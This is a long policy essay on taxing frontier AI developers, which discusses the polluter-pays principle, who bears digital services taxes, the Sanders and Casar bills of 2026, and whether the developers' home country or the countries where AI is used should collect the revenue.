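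In the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Implementation of the Polluter-Pays Principle* (1974), member governments agreed that as a general rule they should not help polluters with these costs, and that any exceptions should be selective and temporary. They allowed some aid for developing new pollution-control technology. By analogy, a government could pay for research into new AI safeguards but should not pay for a developer's ordinary testing. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles concerning Transfrontier Pollution* (1974) covered cross-border pollution, which the 1972 text had left out. It called for solidarity between countries, non-discrimination and an equal right of hearing. These principles concern how a country treats the people its pollution reaches more than what its polluters pay.

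The principle became worldwide in 1992, when governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference. Under Principle 16, national authorities should try to bring environmental costs into prices, on the approach that "the polluter should, in principle, bear the cost of pollution". The cost of pollution covers more than the cost of filters and can include damage that remains. But the commitment is weaker, because authorities need only "endeavour", must consider the public interest and must not distort trade, and because the declaration is not a binding treaty.

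None of these texts was about AI, and much of the worry about frontier AI concerns events that have not happened. The closest precedent is a 1989 OECD recommendation on accidents at hazardous installations, such as chemical plants. It applies the principle before any accident occurs. Under it, operators should pay for reasonable precautions that the authorities require, and governments may charge hazardous installations special fees if they spend the proceeds on preventing and controlling accidental pollution. Operators may also pool their risks through insurance or a common fund.

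The polluter-pays principle covers risks that may never materialise, but it only requires polluters to pay for precautions. A levy on developers that funds official model testing and emergency plans would fit it well, but a levy equal to the expected harm of a catastrophe would go beyond it. Pigou's rule supports the larger charge, because a risk is a cost to the people who bear it even if nothing goes wrong, just as fire insurance costs money in years without a fire. Charging in advance may also be the only option for the worst outcomes, since a catastrophe could leave no company able to pay. But the larger charge is harder to set, because a government can look up what precautions cost but has to guess the expected harm.

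### Who should receive the money

Pigou's argument doesn't require that the money developers pay for harm go to the victims, and paying victims can make matters worse.

William Baumol and Wallace Oates proved the central result in their 1975 book *The Theory of Environmental Policy*. When many people suffer a harm at once and one person's exposure doesn't reduce anyone else's, as with dirty air, efficiency calls for taxing the polluter but not paying the victims. The tax already gives the polluter the right incentive to cut back, and paying the victims adds nothing because they don't decide how much smoke a factory emits.

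Cropper and Oates explain how compensating victims can do damage. Victims can often protect themselves, for example by moving away from a factory or buying an air filter, but they will do less of this if someone else covers their losses. Suppose a hospital expects to lose 10 to data thieves, and a better backup system costing 2 would reduce the loss to 4. A hospital that bears its own losses would buy the system and save 4, but one that receives full compensation has no reason to buy it, so that saving is lost.

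Baumol and Oates held that efficiency does require paying victims when they divide the harm among them, as with acid rain, since rain that falls on one farm can't fall on another. Freeman (1984), in *Depletable Externalities and Pigouvian Taxation*, showed that this was wrong, because the answer depends on whether victims can choose how much of the harm they receive, and a farmer can't choose how much acid rain falls. Freeman also showed that the efficient payment need not be zero, because a payment that victims can't change by anything they do gives them no reason to act differently.

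This leaves more room for paying victims than the original result suggests. A government could give every hospital a fixed sum, and each would still gain by installing backups, but hospitals that thieves never attack would get as much as those they ruin. A fund could instead cover most but not all of a loss, as insurers do, or refuse to pay for losses that ordinary precautions would have prevented. Some victims have no precautions to take. The patient did not choose the hospital's software and could not have improved it, so compensating the patient would do very little to weaken the incentive to take precautions.

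The opposing view, corrective justice, goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. It holds that someone who wrongly gains at another's expense must make good that person's loss. On this view, paying the treasury doesn't settle the debt, just as a driver who dents a neighbour's car can't settle it by giving to charity. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker was right to do so but still owes the owner for the furniture.

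Feinberg's example matters for AI because a corrective tax deliberately allows harm when the benefits outweigh it. In the table, the developer pays a tax of 4 on each of three batches, 12 in all, and does 7 of harm. If the harm falls abroad and the home country keeps the money, its treasury collects 12 and the foreigners who suffered the 7 of harm get nothing. In Pigou's terms, this is just as efficient as giving them all the money.

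Economists commonly call a policy efficient if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, even if they never do. *Pollution Externalities*, a Cato Institute article, applies this test to a factory that has to cut its smoke. The test is easier to defend within one country, because people who lose from one policy may gain from the next and can vote for a government that shares the gains. Peruvians who lose from American AI policy cannot vote in American elections or expect to gain from the next American policy.

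Corrective justice requires a link between a particular harm and whoever caused it, but investigators often can't tell which model a thief used, or whether the thief needed one. A tax on all developers doesn't need that link, but it makes careful companies compensate the victims of careless ones, which is no longer quite corrective justice. People who live with a risk that never materialises may have no loss to compensate. The polluter-pays principle does little to help the victims' case, since the OECD's 1989 text leaves out compensation for the economic consequences of an accident. Principle 13 of the Rio Declaration deals with compensation separately and asks states to develop laws on it.

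When a harm has a known victim, the two arguments can still be combined. Pigou's rule can be used to set the tax rate and corrective justice to determine who receives the money, as long as victims don't receive more for taking less care.

### Whether developers pass the tax on

One objection is that developers will raise their prices to cover the tax, so the cost will fall on customers, such as a bakery in Lyon that uses a chatbot to answer its email.

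In Pigou's argument, higher prices are part of how the tax works. If a product does harm, its price without a tax is too low and people buy too much of it. The OECD's 1972 recommendation likewise called for the prices of goods to include the cost of pollution control. The bakery may be innocent, but before the tax it was not paying the full cost of the service it bought. The objection is more serious for the fairness argument, because its supporters wanted the company that took the profit to pay. It is most serious for representation, because many customers live abroad and have no vote on the tax.

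How much of the tax buyers bear depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers cut back when they receive 1 percent less. In a competitive market, for a small tax:

buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The side of the market that responds more strongly to price bears less of a tax. If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers bear 75 percent. With a $4 tax on a $100 subscription, the price rises to $103, so customers buy about 3 percent less. The seller keeps $99 after tax, 1 percent less than before, so it offers 3 percent less. The price can settle there because both sides want to trade the same amount.

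If 60 percent of the buyers live abroad, they bear 60 percent of the buyers' 75 percent, or 45 percent of the whole tax. Domestic buyers bear 30 percent, and the sellers' side bears the remaining 25 percent. If foreigners also own a fifth of the developers' shares and the sellers' part falls entirely on shareholders, foreign shareholders bear another 5 percent. Foreigners, who have no vote, then bear half of the tax. This is tax exporting, and it can happen even when the legislature intends to charge its own companies.

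Few companies can train the best AI models, so frontier AI is not a perfectly competitive market. A company with market power already charges more than its costs, and how much of a tax it passes on to buyers depends on how sales respond to price. If a monopolist's sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, and its cost per unit is constant, a $10 tax on each unit raises the price by $5. If each 1% price rise instead cuts sales by about 2%, the monopolist charges twice its cost per unit, including the tax, so the same tax raises the price by $20. Market power can therefore make buyers bear less of a tax than they would in a competitive market, or more than the entire tax.

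Monopoly also complicates Pigou's rule. Cropper and Oates report that the best tax on a monopolist is somewhat lower than the harm it causes, because a monopolist already sells too little and a tax makes it sell even less. They also cite estimates by Oates and Strassmann in which this correction is small enough to ignore.

A tax on profit is harder to pass on. If a company makes the most profit at a price of $100, that price is still the most profitable after the government takes a quarter of the profit, so changing it would leave owners with less. This reasoning works best for profit above an ordinary return. If the tax also takes part of the return that investors need, they will eventually invest elsewhere, and customers and workers will bear some of the cost. Lassmann and colleagues (2025), cited in Langenmayr and Muddasani's Amazon study below, found in Facebook data that companies do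 pass corporate taxes on through advertising prices.

Requiring a developer to issue new stock to a public fund works much like a tax on profit. A one-time demand leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company, but it doesn't change the cost of serving another customer or the price that earns the most profit. Existing owners, including foreign ones, therefore bear the charge. If investors expect further demands for stock, they will pay less for shares in the next developer, and some of the burden will move to customers over time.

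A tax on excess profit therefore suits a government that wants owners to bear the cost, and its revenue can pay for compensation. But the tax does not reduce the harm, because it does not change prices or output.

### Who paid the digital services taxes

The closest real test is digital services taxes, which several countries charge on the local revenue of large internet companies. Governments introduced them because those companies paid little profit tax where their users lived. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* explains that if the companies bear the tax, the money comes from their American owners instead of the taxing country's citizens, but it treats who bears the tax as unresolved.

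The companies' own announcements suggest that their customers pay for digital taxes. Tax Notes' *Amazon Hikes Seller Fees in Wake of French Digital Tax* (2019) reports that in August 2019 Amazon told sellers on its French site that it would raise their fees because of France's 3 percent tax. Google adds surcharges to advertising bills. *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, lists these as 5 percent in Austria, 3 percent in Spain, 2.5 percent in Italy, and 2 percent in France and Britain. It also cites a French forecast, made before France's tax began, that consumers would bear about 55 percent of the tax, businesses that use the platforms 40 percent, and the internet companies 5 percent.

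Announcements and forecasts don't show what would have happened without the tax. To estimate this, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2025), in *Navigating the Amazon*, collected data on the fees that Amazon charged other companies for storing, packing and delivering their goods between December 2017 and February 2022. Britain, France, Italy and Spain introduced digital services taxes in that period and Germany did not, so they could compare fees before and after each tax with fees in countries that had no such tax at the time.

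On average, each percentage point of tax raised the fees by 0.5 percent, so Amazon passed on about half. The average hides large differences:

| Country | Tax rate | Estimated rise in Amazon's fees |
|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | 2.5% |
| Spain | 3% | 2.4% |
| Italy | 3% | 1.6%, not statistically significant |
| Britain | 2% | 6.8% |

The British rise is more than three times the tax, which suggests that something else also pushed up fees there. The estimated average rise also varied with the statistical method, from 2 to 5 percent. In their revision of the paper, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) concluded that Amazon had raised its fees by roughly the full amount of the tax in most countries.

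Langenmayr and Muddasani also compared Amazon's prices with outside sellers' prices for identical products, because Amazon owes the tax on fees from outside sellers but not on goods it sells itself. After the tax took effect, outside sellers' prices rose by 0.8 to 2.6 percent relative to Amazon's own, depending on the country. For every euro or pound of tax Amazon paid, shoppers paid an extra 1.1 to 2.7 in Britain, France and Spain, and an extra 0.2 to 1.1 in Italy. Rounding and changes in other Amazon fees may explain why shoppers paid more than the tax.

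French and Spanish law fixes the prices of new books, so sellers there could not pass a fee on to readers, and the study found no effect on book prices in either country. In Britain, which has no such law, book prices rose about as much as those of other goods. This difference makes it less likely that some unrelated trend caused the price rises. If Amazon also raised its own prices to match its rivals', the study would understate what shoppers paid.

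Other evidence suggests that shoppers bear a smaller share. Tsai (2021), in *Incidence of Platform Fees*, studied two increases in Amazon's fees that affected only some products, and found that sellers passed on about 45 percent of the increase to consumers. Amazon chose these increases and they were not taxes, but the reason for a higher fee should make little difference to how much of it sellers pass on.

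Hebous and colleagues used data on services trade from 2005 to 2023 to compare imports of digital and other services in countries with and without the taxes. After a country adopted a tax, its digital imports fell relative to its imports of other services. Customers would have had no reason to buy less if the companies had absorbed the whole tax by accepting lower profits. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since a fall in imports doesn't show how customers and companies divided the cost.

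Hebous and colleagues also describe a theoretical case in which a revenue tax would fall on the company alone. If serving another user costs almost nothing, revenue and profit are nearly the same, so a revenue tax works like a profit tax. This may be close to true of a search advertisement, but it is less true of AI, because every answer uses computing power. A 3 percent revenue tax changes a developer's most profitable price by as much as a 3.1 percent rise in running costs would.

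Judging by these studies, large internet companies probably didn't bear most of these taxes, though much of the evidence comes from Amazon's marketplace. The French tax was meant to reach American shareholders, but it seems to have fallen largely on French sellers and shoppers, who can at least vote on it. Price rises from an American tax on American developers would reach customers abroad, who can't vote on it.

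How much prices rose would depend on which developers had to pay. If a tax covered every frontier developer in the world, customers would have few alternatives, and buyers might bear 75 percent of the tax, as assumed earlier. If it covered only American developers, customers could switch to Chinese models. If that raised the demand elasticity from 1 to 9, the share borne by all buyers would fall to 25 percent, and the share borne by foreign buyers would fall from 45 percent to 15. The developers would then bear most of the tax, but some of the harm would move with the customers to untaxed models.

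## The view that the developers' home country should decide and benefit

Pigou's rule determines how large a tax on developers should be, but not which government should set it or who should get the money. Under the main proposals in Washington, the United States would decide and people in the United States would benefit. China could use the same reasoning to tax Alibaba and DeepSeek for the benefit of people in China.

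### Why the home country has a claim

States have elected legislatures to write tax laws and tax offices to check accounts and penalise companies that don't pay, and no body above them has both. The home country also has more power over a developer than any other government does. India can tax what OpenAI sells there, but the United States can tax the whole company, rewrite the law under which it exists, and make it hard for the company to move abroad.

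This is a good reason for the home country to collect the tax, but a government that collects money does not have to keep it. Members of the European Union collect customs duties at their own borders and pass 75 percent of the money to the Union.

In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a reason for keeping the revenue at home. He argues that because a state forces people to obey laws made in their name, it owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. American company and patent law helps to make an AI founder rich and gives a laid-off clerk in Ohio no claim on the founder's wealth. That law binds the clerk and is made partly in the clerk's name, so the clerk can ask the United States to justify it. On Nagel's view, a laid-off clerk in Manila can't, because that clerk lives under Philippine law. Nagel thinks rich countries must still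 help people anywhere who face starvation or early death, but he sees no further duty to reduce inequality between people who don't share a state.

Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel objected in 2006 that many possible duties to foreigners lie between relieving starvation and treating them as fellow citizens. Whoever makes rules with large effects abroad might at least have to consider foreigners' interests. American law has such effects on the clerk in Manila, since it protects the company whose software replaced the clerk.

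Nagel's argument is also about sharing gains, and it does not justify a home country in harming foreigners. He holds that duties not to kill or enslave people apply to everyone, with or without shared institutions. If criminals used an American model to build a biological weapon, and the US government had let that risk grow, it could not excuse itself because the dead were foreigners. Nagel's argument therefore supports keeping the revenue from a windfall tax at home much more strongly than it supports keeping the revenue from a tax on harm to foreigners.

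In 1988, Robert Goodin defended special duties to fellow citizens without assuming that fellow citizens matter more than other people. He argued that everyone counts equally, but that people get better care if each state looks after its own, just as patients do better when a hospital assigns each of them to a particular doctor. Goodin accepted that if a state can't look after its people, others have to step in. The Philippine government might be in that position if the country lost jobs to American software, and the government lost the taxes on those wages.

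The home country's spending also supports its claim. Developers rely on its courts, power grid and universities, and on research that taxpayers funded. Ramzanali found that the leading American developers pay no federal corporate income tax, so they have yet to pay for these services through that tax. Under the matching principle, this justifies charging them, but only about what the services cost. Other countries have spent money too. Canadian taxpayers supported Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks, the technique behind today's models, and they have no share in what American companies earn from it.

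### Half of the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would make the American public half-owner of the large AI companies through a tax paid in shares. Congress has never used its power to tax in this way, according to *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026), a brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy.

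The company must pay the tax in new shares, issuing enough to give the Treasury 50 percent of the company. A company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000 to the Treasury, and a founder who held 20 percent would then hold 10 percent. The Treasury would receive shares of every class in proportion, so founders could not keep control by giving it only shares with weak voting rights.

Sanders (2026), in *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a Senate speech on June 1, described this as a one-time tax. But the bill also taxes a company whenever it issues more shares, to investors or to its own staff, so that the public's half does not shrink. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the initial tax, and the fund owns half. If the company then sells new shares to investors for $10 billion, the fund receives the same number of new shares for free. The company is now worth $110 billion,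 of which the fund has $55 billion, the new investors $10 billion and the old private owners $45 billion. Raising $10 billion has cost the old owners $5 billion, so they would have a strong reason to borrow instead.

A company would owe the tax if it took in more than $200 million a year from AI. That would cover developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, and companies that run AI data centres, make the chips for them, or build advanced robots. A company that also does other business, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest.

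The definition covers "any corporation or partnership", American or foreign, although Sanders describes his targets as the largest AI companies in the United States. Congress would find it very hard to make a Taiwanese chipmaker or a Chinese developer issue shares. It has more power over American companies that try to leave. After a foreign company bought an American developer, the merged company would remain American for tax purposes if the developer's old shareholders owned more than half of it. It would also remain American if its managers stayed in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. Companies with substantial business in the new country are exempt.

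### Seven commissioners and a dividend

The legal scholars who first proposed such a tax wrote for the LPE Project that they wanted the public to be "owners with a voice". Under the bill, seven commissioners would speak for the public. The president would choose four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them all. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Three would need experience in managing public funds, in AI or in privacy. Of the other four, one would represent labour and another public safety or national security, but no commissioner would represent foreigners or future generations.

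With exactly half the votes, the commissioners could block any decision that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. They would also appoint as many directors to each company's board as their shares allowed. Those directors could promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency, even when doing so would lose the company money. The bill doesn't restrict "public safety" to Americans, so a director could oppose a release because it endangered people in Brazil, but would have no duty to do so.

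One of the bill's safeguards might get in the way of Sanders's aim of letting the public slow AI down. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors. Yet the bill forbids the commissioners to use their votes in ways that coordinate competing companies' conduct. That rule is meant to prevent cartels, but a court might also apply it to a pause at every company at once.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. The bill would allow Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs, on payments to "the American people" and on services such as health care, education and housing. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each of about 343 million residents. The bill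 only authorises this spending, although Wamhoff and colleagues describe the yearly dividend as a requirement. Congress would have to vote for the money and could choose to spend it on housing instead of cheques.

It is unclear whether the fund would have the cash for these payments. No distribution may require it to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from company dividends. Private owners of the same kinds of share would get the same dividends as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Chipmakers earn large profits, but Anthropic ran at a loss in the first half of 2026. In the early years, either the payments would be much smaller than $1,000 or the companies would have less to invest.

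Foreign shareholders would bear part of the cost. If they own a fifth of the companies, as assumed earlier for developers, they would bear $1.4 trillion of the $7 trillion. This is tax exporting, because the bill gives people outside the United States no payment and no vote.

### A tax that rises with unemployment

Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on August 6. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), an article published that May, Casar started from harm to workers. He argued that the tax system rewards employers for replacing people with software, because they save payroll tax, and that a tax on AI would reduce that reward and pay for new jobs.

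A developer would calculate its tax in two ways and owe the larger amount. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* gives the starting rates as 2 percent of the market value of the tokens the developer's models process and 3 percent of what customers and affiliated companies pay for its AI services. In an interview that TaxProf Blog quotes, Casar said he wanted both measures so that companies couldn't escape the tax by redefining a token.

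The token measure gives the larger bill only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the payments the developer receives. A developer that receives $8 billion for its services would owe $240 million under the 3 percent measure. If its models processed tokens worth $14 billion, because it also used the models heavily itself, it would owe $280 million under the token measure.

The starting rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and rise if it goes higher. The bill uses U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the official count of the unemployed. A 3 percent tax on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised $489 million, if all of it were taxable. A year at that pace would pay for about 13,000 jobs that cost $75,000 each. That is very little against the mass unemployment Casar fears, so he wants the rate to climb. Serena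 Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, accepts that the tax will raise little if the predictions of job losses are wrong.

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits that hire people for work such as child care and house building. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health insurance and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money each year could go to training.

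The bill has a separate rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. As Casar's office explains in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the company that runs such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs. An American insurer that replaced staff with a free Chinese model would therefore owe tax, even though the United States has little power over the model's developer.

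The rate would change only with American unemployment. If American software replaced a million call-centre workers in the Philippines while unemployment in the United States stayed at 4 percent, the rate would not change and the Philippines would get nothing. Casar's reason for the tax, that companies which profit from layoffs should pay for new jobs, applies as much to those workers as to workers in Texas. He would need to add Nagel's argument, or Goodin's, to explain why the money should stay in the United States.

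Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The Senate sent Sanders's bill to its Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* lists no action since. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave it almost no chance of passing. The House referred Casar's bill to two committees, and a fourth Democrat, Ro Khanna of California, signed on two weeks later. Both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

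Other Democrats would tax data centres on American soil instead. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy describes a plan by Representative Andrea Salinas to charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year for uses such as affordable housing and cleaning up hazardous waste. A foreign company would pay it on a data centre in Virginia, but an American company would not pay it on one in Norway.

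### What the companies and the president have offered

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. Fortune (2026) describes it as a nationally managed fund, partly seeded by AI companies, that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to American citizens. Tech Policy Press calls the mechanisms vague, and the proposal does not specify how much each company would contribute.

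Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI and wanted other leading AI companies to do the same, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) valued OpenAI at $850 billion in June 2026, which would make a 5 percent stake worth $42.5 billion. If a fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, as Sanders's would, each American would get about $6 a year from OpenAI's shares. If every company on which Sanders bases his $7 trillion estimate gave 5 percent, each American would get about $100 a year.

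Anthropic ties its proposals to the American unemployment rate. According to The Decoder, it suggests measures such as capital accounts for every newborn and insurance against lower wages if the rate is around 5 percent, and broader unemployment insurance if it is around 10 percent. It proposes new taxes only if unemployment passes its historical highs. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also mentions basic income, sovereign wealth funds and sharing company equity for that case, though the company says it is less certain of the right answers there. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a more specific suggestion from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 3 percent federal tax on revenue from the use of models, which the government would redistribute "in some way". In an essay that Anthropic published with its framework, Amodei wrote that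 he deals mainly with American policy because Anthropic is an American company, though he thinks most of his recommendations also matter elsewhere.

In his bill, Sanders lists OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of a sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI proposed one. Anthropic's support was weaker, at least at first, because it published the idea in a list of proposals that it said "don't necessarily represent Anthropic's own policy positions".

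President Trump has talked about government stakes in AI companies but has not made a proposal. On June 5, 2026 he said that a stake could be "a partnership with the American public", according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). When TIME asked him in the autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). His officials disagree about who should benefit. The Treasury secretary wants to put the shares into savings accounts for American children, while the commerce secretary prefers a sovereign wealth fund.

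Trump might acquire AI shares the way his administration has acquired stakes in other companies. The federal government has taken stakes in 41 companies during his second term, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Cato's Tad DeHaven says the administration acquired them without approval from Congress. If it acquired AI shares the same way, it would undercut one of the best reasons for letting the home country decide, which is that its elected legislators can debate a tax and vote on it.

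| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Congress, then seven commissioners | Owners of large AI companies, including foreigners | Everyone in the United States |
| Casar's bill | Congress, then the Labor Department | Developers and some users of open-weight models, and customers if prices rise | People in the United States who need work |
| OpenAI's fund | The US government, with AI companies helping to design it | AI companies in part | American citizens |
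| Anthropic's framework | The US government, once unemployment is high enough | Not settled; Amodei has suggested developers | American workers, and later the wider public |
| Trump's remarks | The president, in deals with companies | Owners if companies give shares away, taxpayers if the government buys them | Americans, perhaps through children's accounts |

OpenAI would pay citizens, while Sanders's office promises a payment to "everyone in America". A Filipino nurse who works in Chicago without American citizenship would get a cheque from Sanders's fund but probably not from OpenAI's. Nagel's argument supports paying the nurse, who has to obey American law, but it applies less fully because the nurse has no vote on that law.

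A government that owns AI shares also has less reason to regulate AI companies strictly. Prospect suggests that Altman may consider 5 percent a small price for protection from regulation. The incentive would be stronger with Sanders's 50 percent. If a safety rule lowered the value of the whole industry by 2 percent, the fund would lose $140 billion and each American's yearly payment would fall by about $20. If the rule mainly prevented harm abroad, voters would have a direct financial reason to oppose it. The bill's goals for directors would counter this incentive, but the politicians who choose the commissioners need the votes of people who receive the payments.

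### Humanity's knowledge and Americans' money

AI models learned from books, songs, journalism, computer code and social media posts, which Sanders calls humanity's "collective intelligence". He bases his bill on the argument that when a public resource produces wealth, the public should share in that wealth. According to the bill's findings, AI's wealth "must benefit humanity".

Even people who reject Sanders's charge that the companies stole this work have some reason to accept the argument. Any one person's posts add almost nothing to a model, so no developer would pay much for them, and nobody could trace their effect on the model's value. But the model could not exist without everyone's combined writing. Paying the public as a whole recognises that joint contribution without pricing each person's part.

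Critics can reply that knowledge, unlike oil, isn't used up. After a model has learned from an encyclopedia, everyone else can still read it. Surgeons also learn from centuries of other people's work, and they owe the public only ordinary taxes, not half of their practices. Sanders would have to say that scale makes the difference, because a few companies are training models on nearly everything that people have written and may put many of the writers out of work. Even then, the argument doesn't justify the figure of 50 percent. Engineers, investors and chip designers contributed to the models too, and the argument doesn't show how much of the value is theirs.

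If developers stole the work, they owe the money to the people who made it, including, for example, a novelist in Lagos whose books went into the training data. Under the bill, that novelist would get nothing, while a toddler in Vermont who made none of the work would get about $1,000 a year.

The claim of joint contribution has the same problem with borders. Much of the training data is in English, but Indians, Nigerians and Britons also write in English, and models learn from Chinese, Spanish and Arabic as well. In his speech, Sanders says that AI's wealth must benefit humanity, then promises payments to the American people without giving a reason for narrowing the group. He compares his fund with Alaska's and Norway's, but those governments pay their own people from oil in their own territory, while most of the people who produced humanity's knowledge never lived in the United States.

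If the fund divided the $350 billion equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $43. An American would get over $950 a year less than under Sanders's plan. But $43 is two weeks' income for someone who lives on $3 a day, so an equal division would probably do more good in total.

A defender of the bill can best reply that humanity's contribution explains why a few owners shouldn't keep all the wealth, but not which government should look after whom. Each government provides for its own residents, and only the United States can take half of OpenAI. Foreigners would also gain if the commissioners blocked dangerous models. If the fund paid everyone in the world equally, about 96 percent of the money would leave the country. American voters would almost certainly refuse that, so a fund that pays only Americans may be the only one they would create.

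The reply makes a stronger case for letting the United States decide than for paying only Americans. The United States has the power to pass the tax, and its voters can remove the people who misuse it. But Goodin's division of labour assumes that every government has the means to do its part, and Kenya has no company like OpenAI to tax. Congress could send only part of the money abroad. If the fund gave a tenth of its distribution to foreigners, each American would get about $100 less, and the $35 billion would provide about $44 a year for each of the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day.

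Sanders could instead remove the references to humanity from the bill's findings and rely on what American law and taxpayers have contributed. This would make the bill consistent, but he would lose his strongest reason for taking half of each company. Research grants and power lines justify a charge closer to what they cost.

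## The view that countries where AI is used should tax it

Kenya has no frontier developer to tax, but Kenyans buy AI services. Under the proposals in Washington, Kenya would receive part of the tax revenue only if American voters chose to send it. Supporters of user-country taxes argue that Kenya has a claim of its own, because some of the developers' income comes from customers there. International tax rules have given such claims little weight for about a century.

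### A rule from the 1920s

After the First World War, a company with business in two countries often owed both tax on the same profit. The League of Nations asked four economists, Gijsbert Bruins, Luigi Einaudi, Edwin Seligman and Josiah Stamp, which country had the better claim. In their 1923 report on double taxation, they answered that people should pay tax according to their "economic allegiance", meaning how much their economic life depends on each country. To measure it, they considered where people produce the wealth, where it is located, where the owner can enforce rights to it, and where the owner lives.

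The economists gave most weight to where wealth was produced and where its owner lived. An Englishman with a factory in Argentina would owe tax on it mainly to Argentina, but tax on shares in an Argentine company mainly to Britain. The economists didn't consider where customers live, but they defined production broadly. They argued that an orange on a tree in California isn't yet wealth, because someone still has to pick it, pack it and carry it to people who want it. A supporter of user-country taxes could similarly argue that an AI model earns nothing until it reaches people who have a use for it.

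*The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) traces the present system to model treaties from the League of Nations' work in 1928. Thousands of treaties between pairs of countries now follow a similar pattern. As Human Rights Watch explains, they generally let a country tax a foreign company's profit only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, a physical presence such as an office or a factory. Even then, the country may tax only the establishment's profit. If a developer opens a sales office in Bengaluru, India can tax the office's profit from marketing but not all the profit the developer makes from Indian customers.

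The rule suited the countries that wrote it. Lyla Latif, a lawyer who teaches at the University of Nairobi, says in taz's *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen* that the United States and European countries were almost the only ones represented in the League's negotiations, because most other countries were under colonial rule. They gave priority to the country where a company or investor resides. The rule was also practical, since a tax inspector can visit an office and read its books.

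Companies can sell AI services in a country without having any presence there. A Kenyan company, for example, can send its questions to a model in Virginia and pay by card. Older internet companies already serve many people in countries where they have no office or pay relatively little tax. Facebook has some 65 million users in Bangladesh and no office there, according to Human Rights Watch. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* reports that Google pays over 80 percent of its corporate taxes in the United States, which provides less than half of its revenue. AI can reduce a country's tax revenue further by replacing local employees, whose wages the country could tax.

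### Taxes on sales and tokens

A government that doesn't want to wait for new treaties can tax revenue instead of profit. Digital services taxes work this way, and governments that use them maintain that their treaties, which cover taxes on income, don't forbid these taxes. France charges companies 3 percent of the revenue they earn from French users through online marketplaces and targeted advertising. The tax applies only to companies with at least €750 million of such revenue worldwide and €25 million in France. It could cover a chatbot's advertisements but probably not its subscriptions, so France would have to widen the tax to reach most of AI developers' revenue there.

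Kenya introduced a 1.5 percent tax in 2021 on foreign streaming platforms, ride-hailing apps and online marketplaces. By 2024 the tax brought in only $5 million a year. That December, Kenya replaced it with an effective 3 percent levy on foreign companies' digital revenue. The two taxes together raised $12 million in one fiscal year, about 20 cents per Kenyan. Human Rights Watch blames the low yield partly on how hard it is for one government to enforce a tax on companies based overseas.

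A tax on revenue also ignores costs. GGI Global Alliance's *The Next Tax Treaty Battle* (2026) raises this objection to taxing gross payments for services. If a developer keeps 40 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, a 3 percent tax takes 7.5 percent of its profit. If it keeps 5 cents, the same tax takes 60 percent, and if it loses money, the tax adds to the loss. A user country may see this as an advantage, because it can collect tax even from a developer that runs at a loss.

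The legislature of the country where a service is used decides on a digital services tax, and that country's treasury receives the money. In France, local customers seem to have borne much of the tax, so it came closer to the matching principle than the government intended.

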